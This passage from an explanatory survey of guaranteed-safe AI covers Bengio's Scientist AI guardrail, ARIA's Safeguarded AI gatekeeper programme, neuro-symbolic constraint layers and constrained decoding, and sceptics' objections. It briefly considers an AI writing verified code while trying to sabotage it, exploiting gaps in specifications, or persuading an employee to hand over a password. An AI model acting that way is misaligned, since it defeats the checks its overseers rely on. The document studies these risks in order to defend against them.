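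Some researchers want symbols inside the AI mainly so that people can trust it. The computer scientists Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb argue for joining neural networks to explicit knowledge and reasoning, partly to address concerns about safety and accountability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that hybrid systems would be more reliable, because neural networks can fail on cases unlike their training data. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning in the hope of making autonomous systems easier to assure. Explicit reasoning may well help an engineer find a mistake, but a guarantee also requires a specification and a verifier.

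### Scientist AI: networks that weigh theories

Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI* that would not pursue goals. Its essential symbols are the theories it uses to explain its data. Its world model would generate these theories, which describe cause and effect. Its *inference machine* would estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. Neural networks would do both jobs, but the theories and questions would be logical statements, in ordinary or formal language.

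They insist on statements because a language model learns which sentences people are likely to write, and people write many false ones. If someone writes "AI will never surpass humans", Scientist AI should treat only the fact that someone wrote it as observed, and infer whether the claim is true. The system can also calculate the probability of a chain of arguments by multiplying the probability of each step, given the steps before it, whereas the probability of a sequence of words does not show whether the argument is right.

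The weight of a theory T depends on how well it predicts the data D and how short it is:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−length of T in bits)

The probability of harm from an action a is then an average over all theories:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, T) · P(T | D)

Suppose two theories explain a chemical plant's records equally well, but one is a single bit longer, so the shorter theory gets a weight of 2/3 and the longer one 1/3. The chance that opening a certain valve causes a leak is 0.1% under the shorter theory and 30% under the longer one, so the weighted average is about 10%. A gatekeeper that blocks every action with a risk above 1% would block opening the valve if it used the average, but would allow it if it used only the shorter theory. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a gatekeeper that averages over theories, a "guardrail" for AI systems that do pursue goals.

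Scientist AI would treat safety instructions similarly. Bengio and colleagues think it is apparently impossible to define the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. The system would therefore consider several interpretations of an instruction, and could reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them, provided these are plausible enough. Perhaps the most attractive feature of the proposal is that it does not require a complete formal specification. But a statement in English has no fixed formal meaning that a proof checker could use.

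The resulting guarantee covers convergence but does not bound the current error. The correct probabilities, relative to the theories and data, are the only optimum of the training objective, so more computation should bring the estimates closer to them. Bengio and colleagues suggest confidence intervals for the error and acknowledge that much is still missing. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models. How to choose the language for the theories is also an open question.

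Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. A second copy of Scientist AI could screen the questions and answers for danger, but whoever controls the system might switch this copy off. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough here and also call for laws and international treaties.

Before the full design is ready, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate the worst that could result from a request. Later, they would train a model from scratch to avoid the habits that today's models pick up from imitating people and seeking reward. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop this approach.

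### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made the most expensive attempt to put GS AI into practice, the £59m Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began under David Dalrymple, the lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". ARIA presented the plan in April 2024, as The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported.

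Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, described a workflow in which frontier models do most of the work and people audit the parts on which the guarantee rests:

1. Frontier models of roughly human ability read scientific papers and data, talk to experts, and propose additions to a mathematical world model and a safety specification. People review every addition, as programmers review changes to code.
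2. A training process turns another frontier model, possibly one far more capable than people, into a neural network that can control a machine and is relatively easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the network keeps the risk below the limit, and produces a certificate.
4. A formally verified checker tests the certificate. If it is valid, people may deploy the network.

Under Dalrymple's plan, the programme would create languages in which AI systems and experts could write many different kinds of model and connect them. A model of an epidemic could then feed into one of the electricity grid when a lockdown changes demand. He didn't want people to hand-code a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world, as he thought the pioneers of symbolic AI had imagined doing. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on this theoretical work lists 22 projects, which are together meant to produce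 a dissertation-length definition of these languages.

One of Dalrymple's examples of a specification shows what such a language has to express:

P(someone suffers harm with the AI in control, but would not have if the AI did nothing) < 0.0001

The verifier has to run the world model twice under the same conditions, once with the AI's actions and once without them. If a storm would have caused a blackout anyway, the AI isn't responsible for it. But this rule also permits an AI to stand by when it could have prevented the blackout. And if the AI has replaced a human operator, the result depends heavily on whether the run without the AI's actions assumes that the operator is still at work or that nobody is.

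The thesis also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped for a worldwide agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. He used a simplified game-theoretic model to argue that such an agreement could become stable if the whole effort took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI during that time.

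ARIA set aside £18m for the machine-learning strand, which was to adapt frontier models for the workflow. The money would go to a single non-profit organisation with strong security, because Dalrymple expected the results to make AI less prone to accidents but also easier to misuse. Other teams would try the method in areas such as electricity grids, clinical trials and supply chains.

### The change of course

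ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before the deadline for its main round of applications. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team was worth much less. He had already thought he would probably reject all the applicants, and when he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the strand immediately.

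ARIA then changed its plan for applications. It had intended to fund AI controllers for physical systems, partly to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper can contain an AI only if people cannot bypass it, and by then they could use powerful models without one. ARIA dropped its next funding call for such controllers and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. Researchers on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and were building models of those chains.

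Between that November and May 2026, Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18m to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper "has become less likely", and that the programme will therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

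A first call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July 2026, and a rolling one opened on 4 September. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks for security-critical software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a clear statement of the attacks and assumptions considered. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will try to break what they build.

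The change of course is weak evidence about whether the original workflow could have worked, because ARIA never tried it in full. The machine-learning strand ended after a phase in which up to five teams had 3.5 months to write proposals. ARIA says it wrongly forecast how fast AI would progress and how openly developers would release it. These errors weaken the political case for a gatekeeper more than the technical one.

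### Verifying what the AI makes

The programme now proposes to verify what AI systems *produce* and leave the systems themselves unverified. This is a third position, between the hope of containing advanced AI with proofs and the view that formal guarantees have little to offer. Someone who doubts that anyone can model society or define harm can still accept a proof about software such as a firewall.

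A formally verified firewall was Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in November 2025. Power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires, which leaves them open to attack. People could specify that the firewall lets a message through only if it comes from an approved sender and carries a valid key. An AI would write the program together with a proof, and a small trusted checker would accept or reject the proof. If the proof is valid, the firewall meets the specification even if the AI that wrote it was trying to sabotage it.

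The saboteur can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out. The rule about senders and keys, for example, doesn't require the firewall to let legitimate messages through or prevent it from leaking a key through its response times. Ammann acknowledges that trust becomes concentrated in specifications and assumptions as verification grows, and part of the programme aims to help people inspect them. The red team is useful here too, because it attacks the running software and can exploit a false assumption.

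This approach has a better record than any of the more ambitious agendas. Ammann notes that in DARPA's HACMS programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Proofs have historically required far more effort as systems grow, but Ammann is betting that AI can change this. Tegmark and Omohundro had also recommended starting with secure computers and infrastructure, because the requirement that nobody gets in without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally. They saw this, however, as a step towards AI that itself consists of proof-carrying code.

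Verified products can be useful without an international agreement. A gatekeeper offers no protection against an AI that someone runs without one, but a water company with a sound firewall has some protection whichever AI an attacker uses. However, much of what AI does never takes the form of a product that people can verify before they use it. For example, an AI could persuade an employee to hand over a password without violating the firewall's specification.

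Proofs about products also do not make the AI that writes them safe. Ammann says that AI agents can speed up verification without people having to trust them blindly, but that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. One of her open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The original programme aimed for guarantees that would hold even if the models did not remain steerable.

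## Building logical rules into neural networks

A gatekeeper leaves the AI as it is and blocks any output that fails verification. Some researchers instead want to change the network itself so that its outputs always obey certain rules. They don't need a world model, because the rules apply to the outputs and not to their effects. For example, a route planner's road segments must form one connected route, and a classifier that labels something a dog must also label it an animal. Such rules guarantee much less than "nobody comes to harm" would, but engineers can already enforce some of them without exception.

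Engineers first calculate the total probability the network assigns to answers that obey the rule, whether they use a training penalty or an output layer that cannot break it.

### A penalty for breaking the rule

Suppose a network classifies a picture of a vehicle and outputs separate probabilities of 0.6 for "car", 0.3 for "lorry" and 0.2 for "bus". The rule is that exactly one label applies. Nothing in the network enforces this (the probabilities don't add up to 1), so we can treat the outputs as three independent yes-or-no answers and work out the probability of each combination the rule allows.

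| Car | Lorry | Bus | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| no | yes | no | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| no | no | yes | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

These add up to 48.8%. The other 51.2% of the probability falls on outcomes that break the rule, with 22.4% on "none of the three" and 28.8% on combinations of two or three labels.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn this sum into a training penalty by taking minus its logarithm. This is the *semantic loss*, and here it is −ln 0.488 = 0.717. For a rule α and outputs p₁ to pₙ, the general formula is

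L(α, p) = −ln Σ ∏ qᵢ

where the sum runs over all assignments of true and false that satisfy α. In each product, qᵢ is pᵢ if the assignment makes output i true, and 1 − pᵢ if it makes it false.

Xu and colleagues derive the loss formula from a short list of requirements. A stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one, which implies that two rules with the same meaning have the same loss. Outputs of exactly 0 and 1 that satisfy the rule must have zero loss. If the rule fixes only the value of a single output, the loss must equal the ordinary training loss for a label with that value. Together with a few more technical requirements, these leave only one formula, up to a constant factor.

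Penalties based on fuzzy logic don't meet the requirement about meaning, because two ways of writing the same rule can produce different penalties. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one". One always equaled 1, whatever the network's outputs, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn from.

In training, engineers multiply the semantic loss by a weight and add it to the usual loss. For the vehicle picture, the slope of the semantic loss pushes the output for "car" up and the other two down. If the outputs reach 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the valid share rises to 74.7% and the semantic loss falls to 0.292. It reaches 0 only when one output is exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0. Any of the three outputs can be the 1, so a network that labels every picture "bus" with complete certainty also has no semantic loss. It needs labelled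 examples to learn the difference between a bus and a car.

### What the penalty achieves

Calculating the penalty doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works on unlabelled images. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and thousands of unlabelled ones. The penalty raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images were labelled, the penalty made almost no difference, because the network already satisfied the rule on nearly all of its training examples.

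More complicated rules are a better test, so another experiment had a network find the shortest route between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections removed. The network got 85.9% of the individual connections right, but only 7.0% of its answers were valid routes. A grid of this size has 24 connections, and if mistakes were independent, a network with that accuracy would get them all right less than 3% of the time. Adding the penalty raised the share of valid routes to 69.9% and the share of correct routes from 5.6% to 28.5%.

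This is a large improvement, but three in ten answers were still not routes. A heavier penalty would probably reduce that share, but training would still trade the rule off against other goals.

### From a penalty to a guarantee

A constraint layer removes the invalid answers. In the vehicle example, it keeps the three valid combinations and divides each probability by their sum, 0.488. "Car" then gets 0.689, "lorry" 0.197 and "bus" 0.115 (the total exceeds 1 because of rounding), and every other combination gets exactly 0. The system obeys the rule on every input, including those unlike anything in its training data, and would do so even if the network were untrained.

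The division can also hide useful information. Suppose an existing network gives each label a probability of 0.01. It then gives 97% to "none of the three", which may well be right if the picture shows a horse. A constraint layer added afterwards would turn this into a one-in-three chance for each vehicle, and the output would no longer show that the rule was wrong for this picture. An engineer who adds such a layer to a finished network should therefore record the valid share before the division, here about 3%, and treat a very low value as a warning.

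Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built a constraint layer for any rule in propositional logic. It computes the probability of an answer y to an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the network's probability for the answer, c is 1 if the answer obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and Z is the sum of q · c over all possible answers. In the vehicle example, Z is 0.488.

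Their layer also drops the assumption that the outputs are independent. Suppose half of the street photographs in a dataset show rain, and umbrellas appear mostly in those. A network that gives "rain" and "umbrella" independent probabilities of 0.5 must assign 25% to an umbrella without rain. No rule forbids this combination, so the constraint can't correct the estimate. But q can be a mixture, for example an equal mix of one distribution that gives each label an independent probability of 0.9 and another that gives each 0.1. Each label still has an overall probability of 0.5, but an umbrella without rain gets only 9%. The layer can therefore learn which valid answers are likely, as well as exclude the invalid ones.

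Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the grid routes and on two other tasks. In one, a network was given a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict their ranking of another four. In the other, it had to find the easiest route across a 12 × 12 map from the computer game Warcraft II, using only a picture of the terrain. They compared the layer with an ordinary network, with semantic loss, and with a version of semantic loss that also pushes the network to concentrate its probability on few answers.

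| Task | Method | Whole answer correct | Individual labels correct | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid route | Ordinary network | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| | Semantic loss, concentrated | 30.1% | 83.0% | 91.6% |
| | Constraint layer | 37.6% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Sushi ranking | Ordinary network | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
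| | Semantic loss, concentrated | 18.2% | 71.5% | 96.0% |
| | Constraint layer | 20.8% | 72.4% | 100% |
| Warcraft route | Ordinary network | 55.0% | 97.7% | 56.9% |
| | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 97.7% | 61.2% |
| | Constraint layer | 78.2% | 96.3% | 100% |

(The valid shares for semantic loss are somewhat higher here than in Xu and colleagues' own experiments.)

The Warcraft result is the most impressive. The constraint layer found the lowest-cost route on 78.2% of the maps, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary network. Filtering out the ordinary network's invalid routes could not have raised its 55.0%, and would have left 43% of the maps with no route. The guarantee therefore made the system more accurate here, perhaps because the network could use its capacity to choose among valid routes. The constraint layer did worse on individual squares, but a different route with almost the same cost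 gets many squares "wrong" at once. According to Ahmed and colleagues, when the layer missed the lowest-cost route, the route it chose was very close in cost.

### Hierarchies and numbers

Some rules are simple enough to enforce with a layer that needs less computation. In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz present one for hierarchies, where every rule has the form "if dog, then animal". The layer raises each class's score to at least the highest score among the classes below it. If the network outputs 0.7 for "dog" and 0.4 for "animal", the layer raises "animal" to 0.7. The system can therefore never report a dog without also reporting an animal, whatever the threshold for reporting a label.

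Ahmed and colleagues compared their more general layer with an earlier version of this one on twelve real datasets, with between 56 and 4,130 classes. Both layers always obeyed the hierarchy, but the more general layer predicted the full set of labels correctly more often on eleven of the twelve datasets. On one set of medical images, for example, it did so for 86.1% of the images, compared with 79.8% for the other layer. On the twelfth dataset, which covered gene functions, each layer got the full set of labels right for just under 2% of the genes, so more than 98% of its answers were at least partly wrong even though they all obeyed the rules.

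Labels are either true or false, but a robot controller outputs speeds and distances. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, handle rules about numbers by giving the network a separate output branch for each way of satisfying the rule. If an output x must be either at least 2 or at most −2, and r is the network's raw output, the two branches could be

x = 2 + max(0, r)

x = −2 − max(0, −r)

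A raw output of 0.5 becomes 2.5 in the upper branch and −2 in the lower one. A raw output of −3 becomes 2 or −5. No raw output can produce an x between −2 and 2 in either branch, so the rule holds whichever branch the network learns to choose. (In their experiments, Hoernle and colleagues used a smooth function instead of the one with the sharp corner.)

The rules can combine any number of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Many physical limits are not linear. For example, a car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, and a linear formula can't contain v². But engineers can use a straight line that lies above the curve. Between 10 and 20 metres per second, a gap of at least 3v − 20 metres is always enough. At 15 metres per second, this rule requires 25 metres, although the car needs only 22.5 to stop. The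 line is a sound overapproximation, so the required gap may be larger than necessary but is never too small, as long as the car brakes as well as assumed.

Hoernle and colleagues also tested MultiplexNet on photographs from 100 classes in 20 groups, such as maples and oaks in the group "trees". Their rule required the network to give one group a very high probability, for example 95%. An ordinary network met this requirement on 83.8% of the photographs and a network with a fuzzy-logic penalty on 85.8%, while MultiplexNet always met it. MultiplexNet's accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary network's for groups (85.4% against 84.0%) and slightly lower for individual classes (74.4% against 75.0%). Such a rule can backfire, because MultiplexNet must give one group a very high probability even on the nearly 15% of photographs where it picks the wrong group.

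Hoernle and colleagues also warn that an autonomous machine may need to leave its permitted range to avoid something worse. A constraint layer prevents this, whereas a penalty would still allow it.

The main technical limit is the number of branches. If a rule has 30 conditions of the form "A or B", each about different things, there are 2³⁰ ways to choose one alternative from each, which would mean over a billion branches. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a network of this type would need trillions of branches for the routes in their experiments.

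The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes another design, NESTER, which enforces rules in a separate constraint program rather than in the network's last layer. The program takes the network's outputs and applies rules about both categories and numbers, and engineers train the whole system together. De Smet and De Raedt's comparison includes a later system for numerical rules, DRL, which Mihaela Stoian and Giunchiglia published in 2025. DRL also works with linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", and does not use fuzzy logic.

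### Programs that calculate the answer

A system can predict only the basic facts and derive everything else from them, instead of checking whether several predictions fit together. *DeepProbLog* (2018), by Robin Manhaeve and colleagues, introduced a programming language of the same name that does this with logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions mechanically. In DeepProbLog, neural networks supply some of the facts through neural predicates.

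The standard example is adding handwritten digits. A neural predicate called "digit" takes an image and gives a probability for each number from 0 to 9. The extended paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), gives the only rule the program needs. The sum of two images is Z if the first image shows the digit X, the second shows the digit Y, and Z is X + Y.

Suppose the network gives the first image an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8, and the second a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 6. The program goes through the combinations:

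| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

As with the alarm, a label for the sum is enough for training. If the label is 13, training raises the probability that the first image is an 8 and the second a 5. To add longer numbers, the programmer writes another rule that builds a number from a list of digits and uses the same neural predicate for every image.

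The network cannot get the addition wrong because the program does the adding. But the network can misread a digit, and the program will then add the wrong numbers. The network can also learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it assigns the wrong values to digits but the sums are still correct.

MultiplexNet can sometimes learn even without the sums as labels. Hoernle and colleagues gave it sets of four images, the first two showing single digits and the last two showing their sum. Using only the rule that the images formed a correct addition, it learned to recognise digits with 97.5% accuracy. This figure comes from the best five runs, because the outcome depended heavily on the network's random starting parameters.

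Keeping the rules in a program has a safety advantage over training with a penalty, which changes the network's parameters but leaves no rule to inspect afterwards. In a DeepProbLog program, an engineer can see which digits led to a sum, correct one and get a new result. Marra and colleagues note that such an explanation is faithful to the logical steps but doesn't explain how the network arrived at the digits.

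### The cost of adding up

Semantic loss, Ahmed and colleagues' layer and DeepProbLog all require computing the total probability of the assignments that satisfy a formula, a problem called *weighted model counting*. (A "model" here is an assignment that makes the formula true, not a world model.) The number of possible assignments doubles with each additional output. On a 12 × 12 map, where each square is either part of the route or not, there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible assignments, a 44-digit number.

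Going through them all is infeasible, and probably no shortcut works for every formula, because weighted model counting is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. For example, if every condition has the form "A or B", setting every variable to true satisfies them all, but counting the solutions to such formulas is still #P-hard.

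Many individual formulas do have shortcuts. To find the probability that exactly one label is true in the vehicle example, we can go through the labels one at a time and keep track of only two numbers.

| Labels so far | None is true | Exactly one is true |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Car, lorry | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 |
| Car, lorry, bus | 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 | 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.488 |

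The result is the same 0.488. This method saves very little work with three labels, but with 1,000 labels it needs about 3,000 multiplications, while the original formula needs about a million (1,000 products of 1,000 factors each).

The procedure is an example of an *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed network of additions and multiplications that calculates the probability of a formula. A program called a compiler can produce one from a logical formula by replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition, but it usually has to rewrite the formula first. In the alarm example, the probability of a burglary was 0.2 and that of an earthquake 0.1. Adding them gives 0.3 for "burglary or earthquake", which is too high because it double-counts the case where both happen. The compiler can rewrite the formula as "burglary, or no burglary and an earthquake". These alternatives can't both be true,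 so the circuit can add their probabilities, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Similarly, the two sides of an "and" must not share any variables if the circuit is to multiply their probabilities.

Compiling is the hard part because, in the worst case, the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula. But engineers only have to compile a rule once and can then reuse the circuit for every training example, since only the probabilities change. According to Ahmed and colleagues, rules from real applications often compile into small circuits because the same sub-problems recur in them.

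Until recently, even small circuits were slow. Graphics processors, which make neural networks fast, work best on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, but circuits are irregular and lack most of their possible connections. Most software therefore processed circuits one node at a time. In *KLay*, Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) showed that circuits can be made to suit these processors, which some researchers had concluded was not possible. Their software sorts the nodes into layers so that the processor can calculate a whole layer at once, and it merges repeated parts of the circuit. They measured the time for one training step on a batch of 128 examples.

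| Task | Nodes in the circuit | Circuit, node by node (ordinary processor) | Circuit, KLay (graphics processor) | Neural network (graphics processor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 2,408 | 17 ms | 0.46 ms | 0.51 ms |
| 4 × 4 grid route | 6,610 | 46 ms | 0.49 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Label hierarchy | 9,730 | 127 ms | 1.03 ms | 0.20 ms |
| 12 × 12 Warcraft route | 1,110,234 | 11,485 ms | 1.59 ms | 2.80 ms |

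The Warcraft circuit became about 7,000 times faster and took less time to run than the neural network beside it. Running the circuit is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for a rule that compiles into about a million nodes. Ahmed and colleagues give the size of their own Warcraft circuit as 10¹⁰, so much larger that the two teams must have compiled different formulas or measured size differently.

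KLay makes circuits faster to evaluate, but it doesn't stop them from growing. When a DeepProbLog program added single digits, KLay cut the time for one pass through the training data from about four minutes to just over a second, and it was just as fast with two-digit numbers. The circuit grew from 776 nodes for single digits to 12,660 for two-digit numbers and 1,015,867 for three-digit numbers. The three-digit circuit has about one node for each of the million possible combinations of digits, so it is barely more compact than a plain list of them. If the growth continued at this rate, four-digit numbers would need nearly a hundred million nodes.

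### Valid answers without the full sum

A system can obey a rule by finding one valid answer, without computing the sum over all valid answers that exact probabilities require. Marra and colleagues describe systems that take advantage of this. In training, these systems avoid the sum by using an approximation that only computes how likely each output is given the others. To predict, they use an exact solver to search for the best answer that satisfies every constraint. The search can take very long in the worst case, but any answer it returns is valid, even if the training approximation was rough.

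Researchers have used this method to design proteins. A useful protein may have to meet several conditions at once, for example on its electric charge, how often each amino acid occurs and which amino acids sit at particular positions. Neural networks that generate proteins without a solver have trouble reliably meeting them all.

The solver also doesn't have to be differentiable, though Xu and colleagues built that requirement into semantic loss. Marra and colleagues say it is a common misconception that differentiability is necessary. One alternative is to run the solver several times with slightly different inputs and use the changes in its answers to estimate how to adjust the network. Another is to use the solver to find facts that are consistent with the rules and the data, then use them as labels.

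For safety cases that depend on a probability, some algorithms compute lower and upper bounds on the sum and narrow the gap until they run out of time. A gatekeeper that has to keep a risk below 1% can then approve an action if the algorithm has shown that the risk lies between 0.2% and 0.8%, without knowing the exact figure. Other methods train a neural network to estimate the sum, which makes repeated calculations fast. But these estimates come without bounds, so they can't serve as certificates, though they may be good enough for training.

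Building a rule into a network helps only if the rule is good. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a system perform worse or give answers unlike anything in its training data.

### Constrained decoding

Engineers can also apply rules to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. In *constrained decoding*, a program tracks the text as the model writes it, sets the probability of any token that can't lead to text that obeys the rules to 0, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. Chiatti and colleagues classify methods that make a language model follow a grammar in this way as systems with constraint layers.

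For example, suppose a model has to write a dose as a whole number from 10 to 50, and that each digit is one token. The program lets it begin with any digit from 1 to 5. Any digit may follow a 3, but only 0 may follow a 5. The model can't write 55, or answer with a paragraph of advice. As long as it isn't cut off, it will give a dose in the permitted range, but that dose may still be wrong for the patient.

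This token-by-token method can seriously distort what the model writes. Say a model controls two valves, and a rule forbids it to open valve 3. Without the rule, the model would choose among three commands:

| Command | Without the rule | Exact renormalisation | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open valve 3 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Open valve 2 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| Close valve 3 | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

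The model's first word is "open" with a probability of 90%. The program can't block this word, because "open valve 2" is a valid command. After "open", the program allows only valve 2, so a command that originally had a probability of less than 1% is now produced 90% of the time. A constraint layer that renormalised over whole commands would instead choose "close valve 3" 91.7% of the time. Both methods always obey the rule, but the difference between them could matter a great deal in a chemical plant.

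To avoid the distortion, the program would have to know the total probability of all the valid texts that begin with "open". This is the same kind of sum as before, and nobody can calculate it exactly for long texts from a language model. A simple alternative is to let the model write whole commands and throw away the invalid ones. This gives the right proportions, but in the example the model would need about nine attempts on average, and with a stricter rule it might need millions.

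Constrained decoding is much less sensitive to the number of possible outputs than methods that add up all the valid ones. A grammar of a few dozen rules can describe infinitely many texts, and the decoder only has to track the current text's position in the grammar. A programming language's grammar can thus guarantee that the model writes code without syntax errors, even in very long programs, but not that the code never deletes the wrong file, because that depends on what the code does when it runs. Marra and colleagues mention that researchers in programming languages and formal verification also try to enforce more general formal properties on generated text. The difficult step for such properties is telling whether the model can still complete an unfinished program acceptably.

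## The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that constraint layers and proofs can give strong guarantees about a powerful AI that acts in the physical and social world. They mostly accept narrower results, such as a constraint layer's guarantee that a predicted route is connected, or a proof that a firewall drops every message without a valid key.

Some advocates have promised just that. In *Provably Safe AI*, a 2023 talk given three months after his paper with Omohundro, Tegmark called for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* give detailed objections to such hopes. Nora Ammann was responding mainly to these two in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

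Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. He estimates that about a million developers use it. He also attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and declined to be a co-author.

### What they claim and what they concede

Four of the sceptics' claims are about parts of the design. Dickson argues that any proof will be about a simplified and uncertain model of the world. Ammann, discussing the difficulty of specifying safety, quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He also expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the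 tasks machine learning does best.

Commenters on Dickson's essay added that proving a program resists attack requires a description of the program, but proving it never harms anything else requires describing everything it might affect, including undiscovered flaws in other people's software.

The sceptics concede a good deal. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats this as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs. He would find the advocates' claims much more reasonable if they only wanted rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks most of them expect to prove a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that this leaves out a middle option, which is to prove a limit on the probability of failure. Dickson's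 criticism applies much better to Tegmark's talk than to the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows an acceptable risk ε.

### Rice's theorem

Other critics argue that the project is mathematically impossible. According to Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

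*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains how this applies to safety. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever carry out a certain unsafe action. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q and then carries out the unsafe action. Assuming Q itself does nothing unsafe, the new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

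Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, in the paper CSER was replying to, add that a superintelligent machine could run any program. Making it safe would therefore require a checker that works for every program, but no such checker exists.

CSER answers that engineers need to reason about particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Omohundro similarly wants engineers to design systems that provably meet specified safety criteria against a specified class of attackers. A gatekeeper that releases only programs with a valid proof does not need to determine whether the programs it rejects are dangerous.

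This answers the argument from Rice's theorem, although we can't use the theorem to estimate how many of the harmless programs that the gatekeeper rejects will be useful. CSER also suggests building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is harder to imagine now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code, so each new program would need its own proof.

### Safe, trusted and general

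Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system can't have all three of the properties in their title. They define these as follows:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
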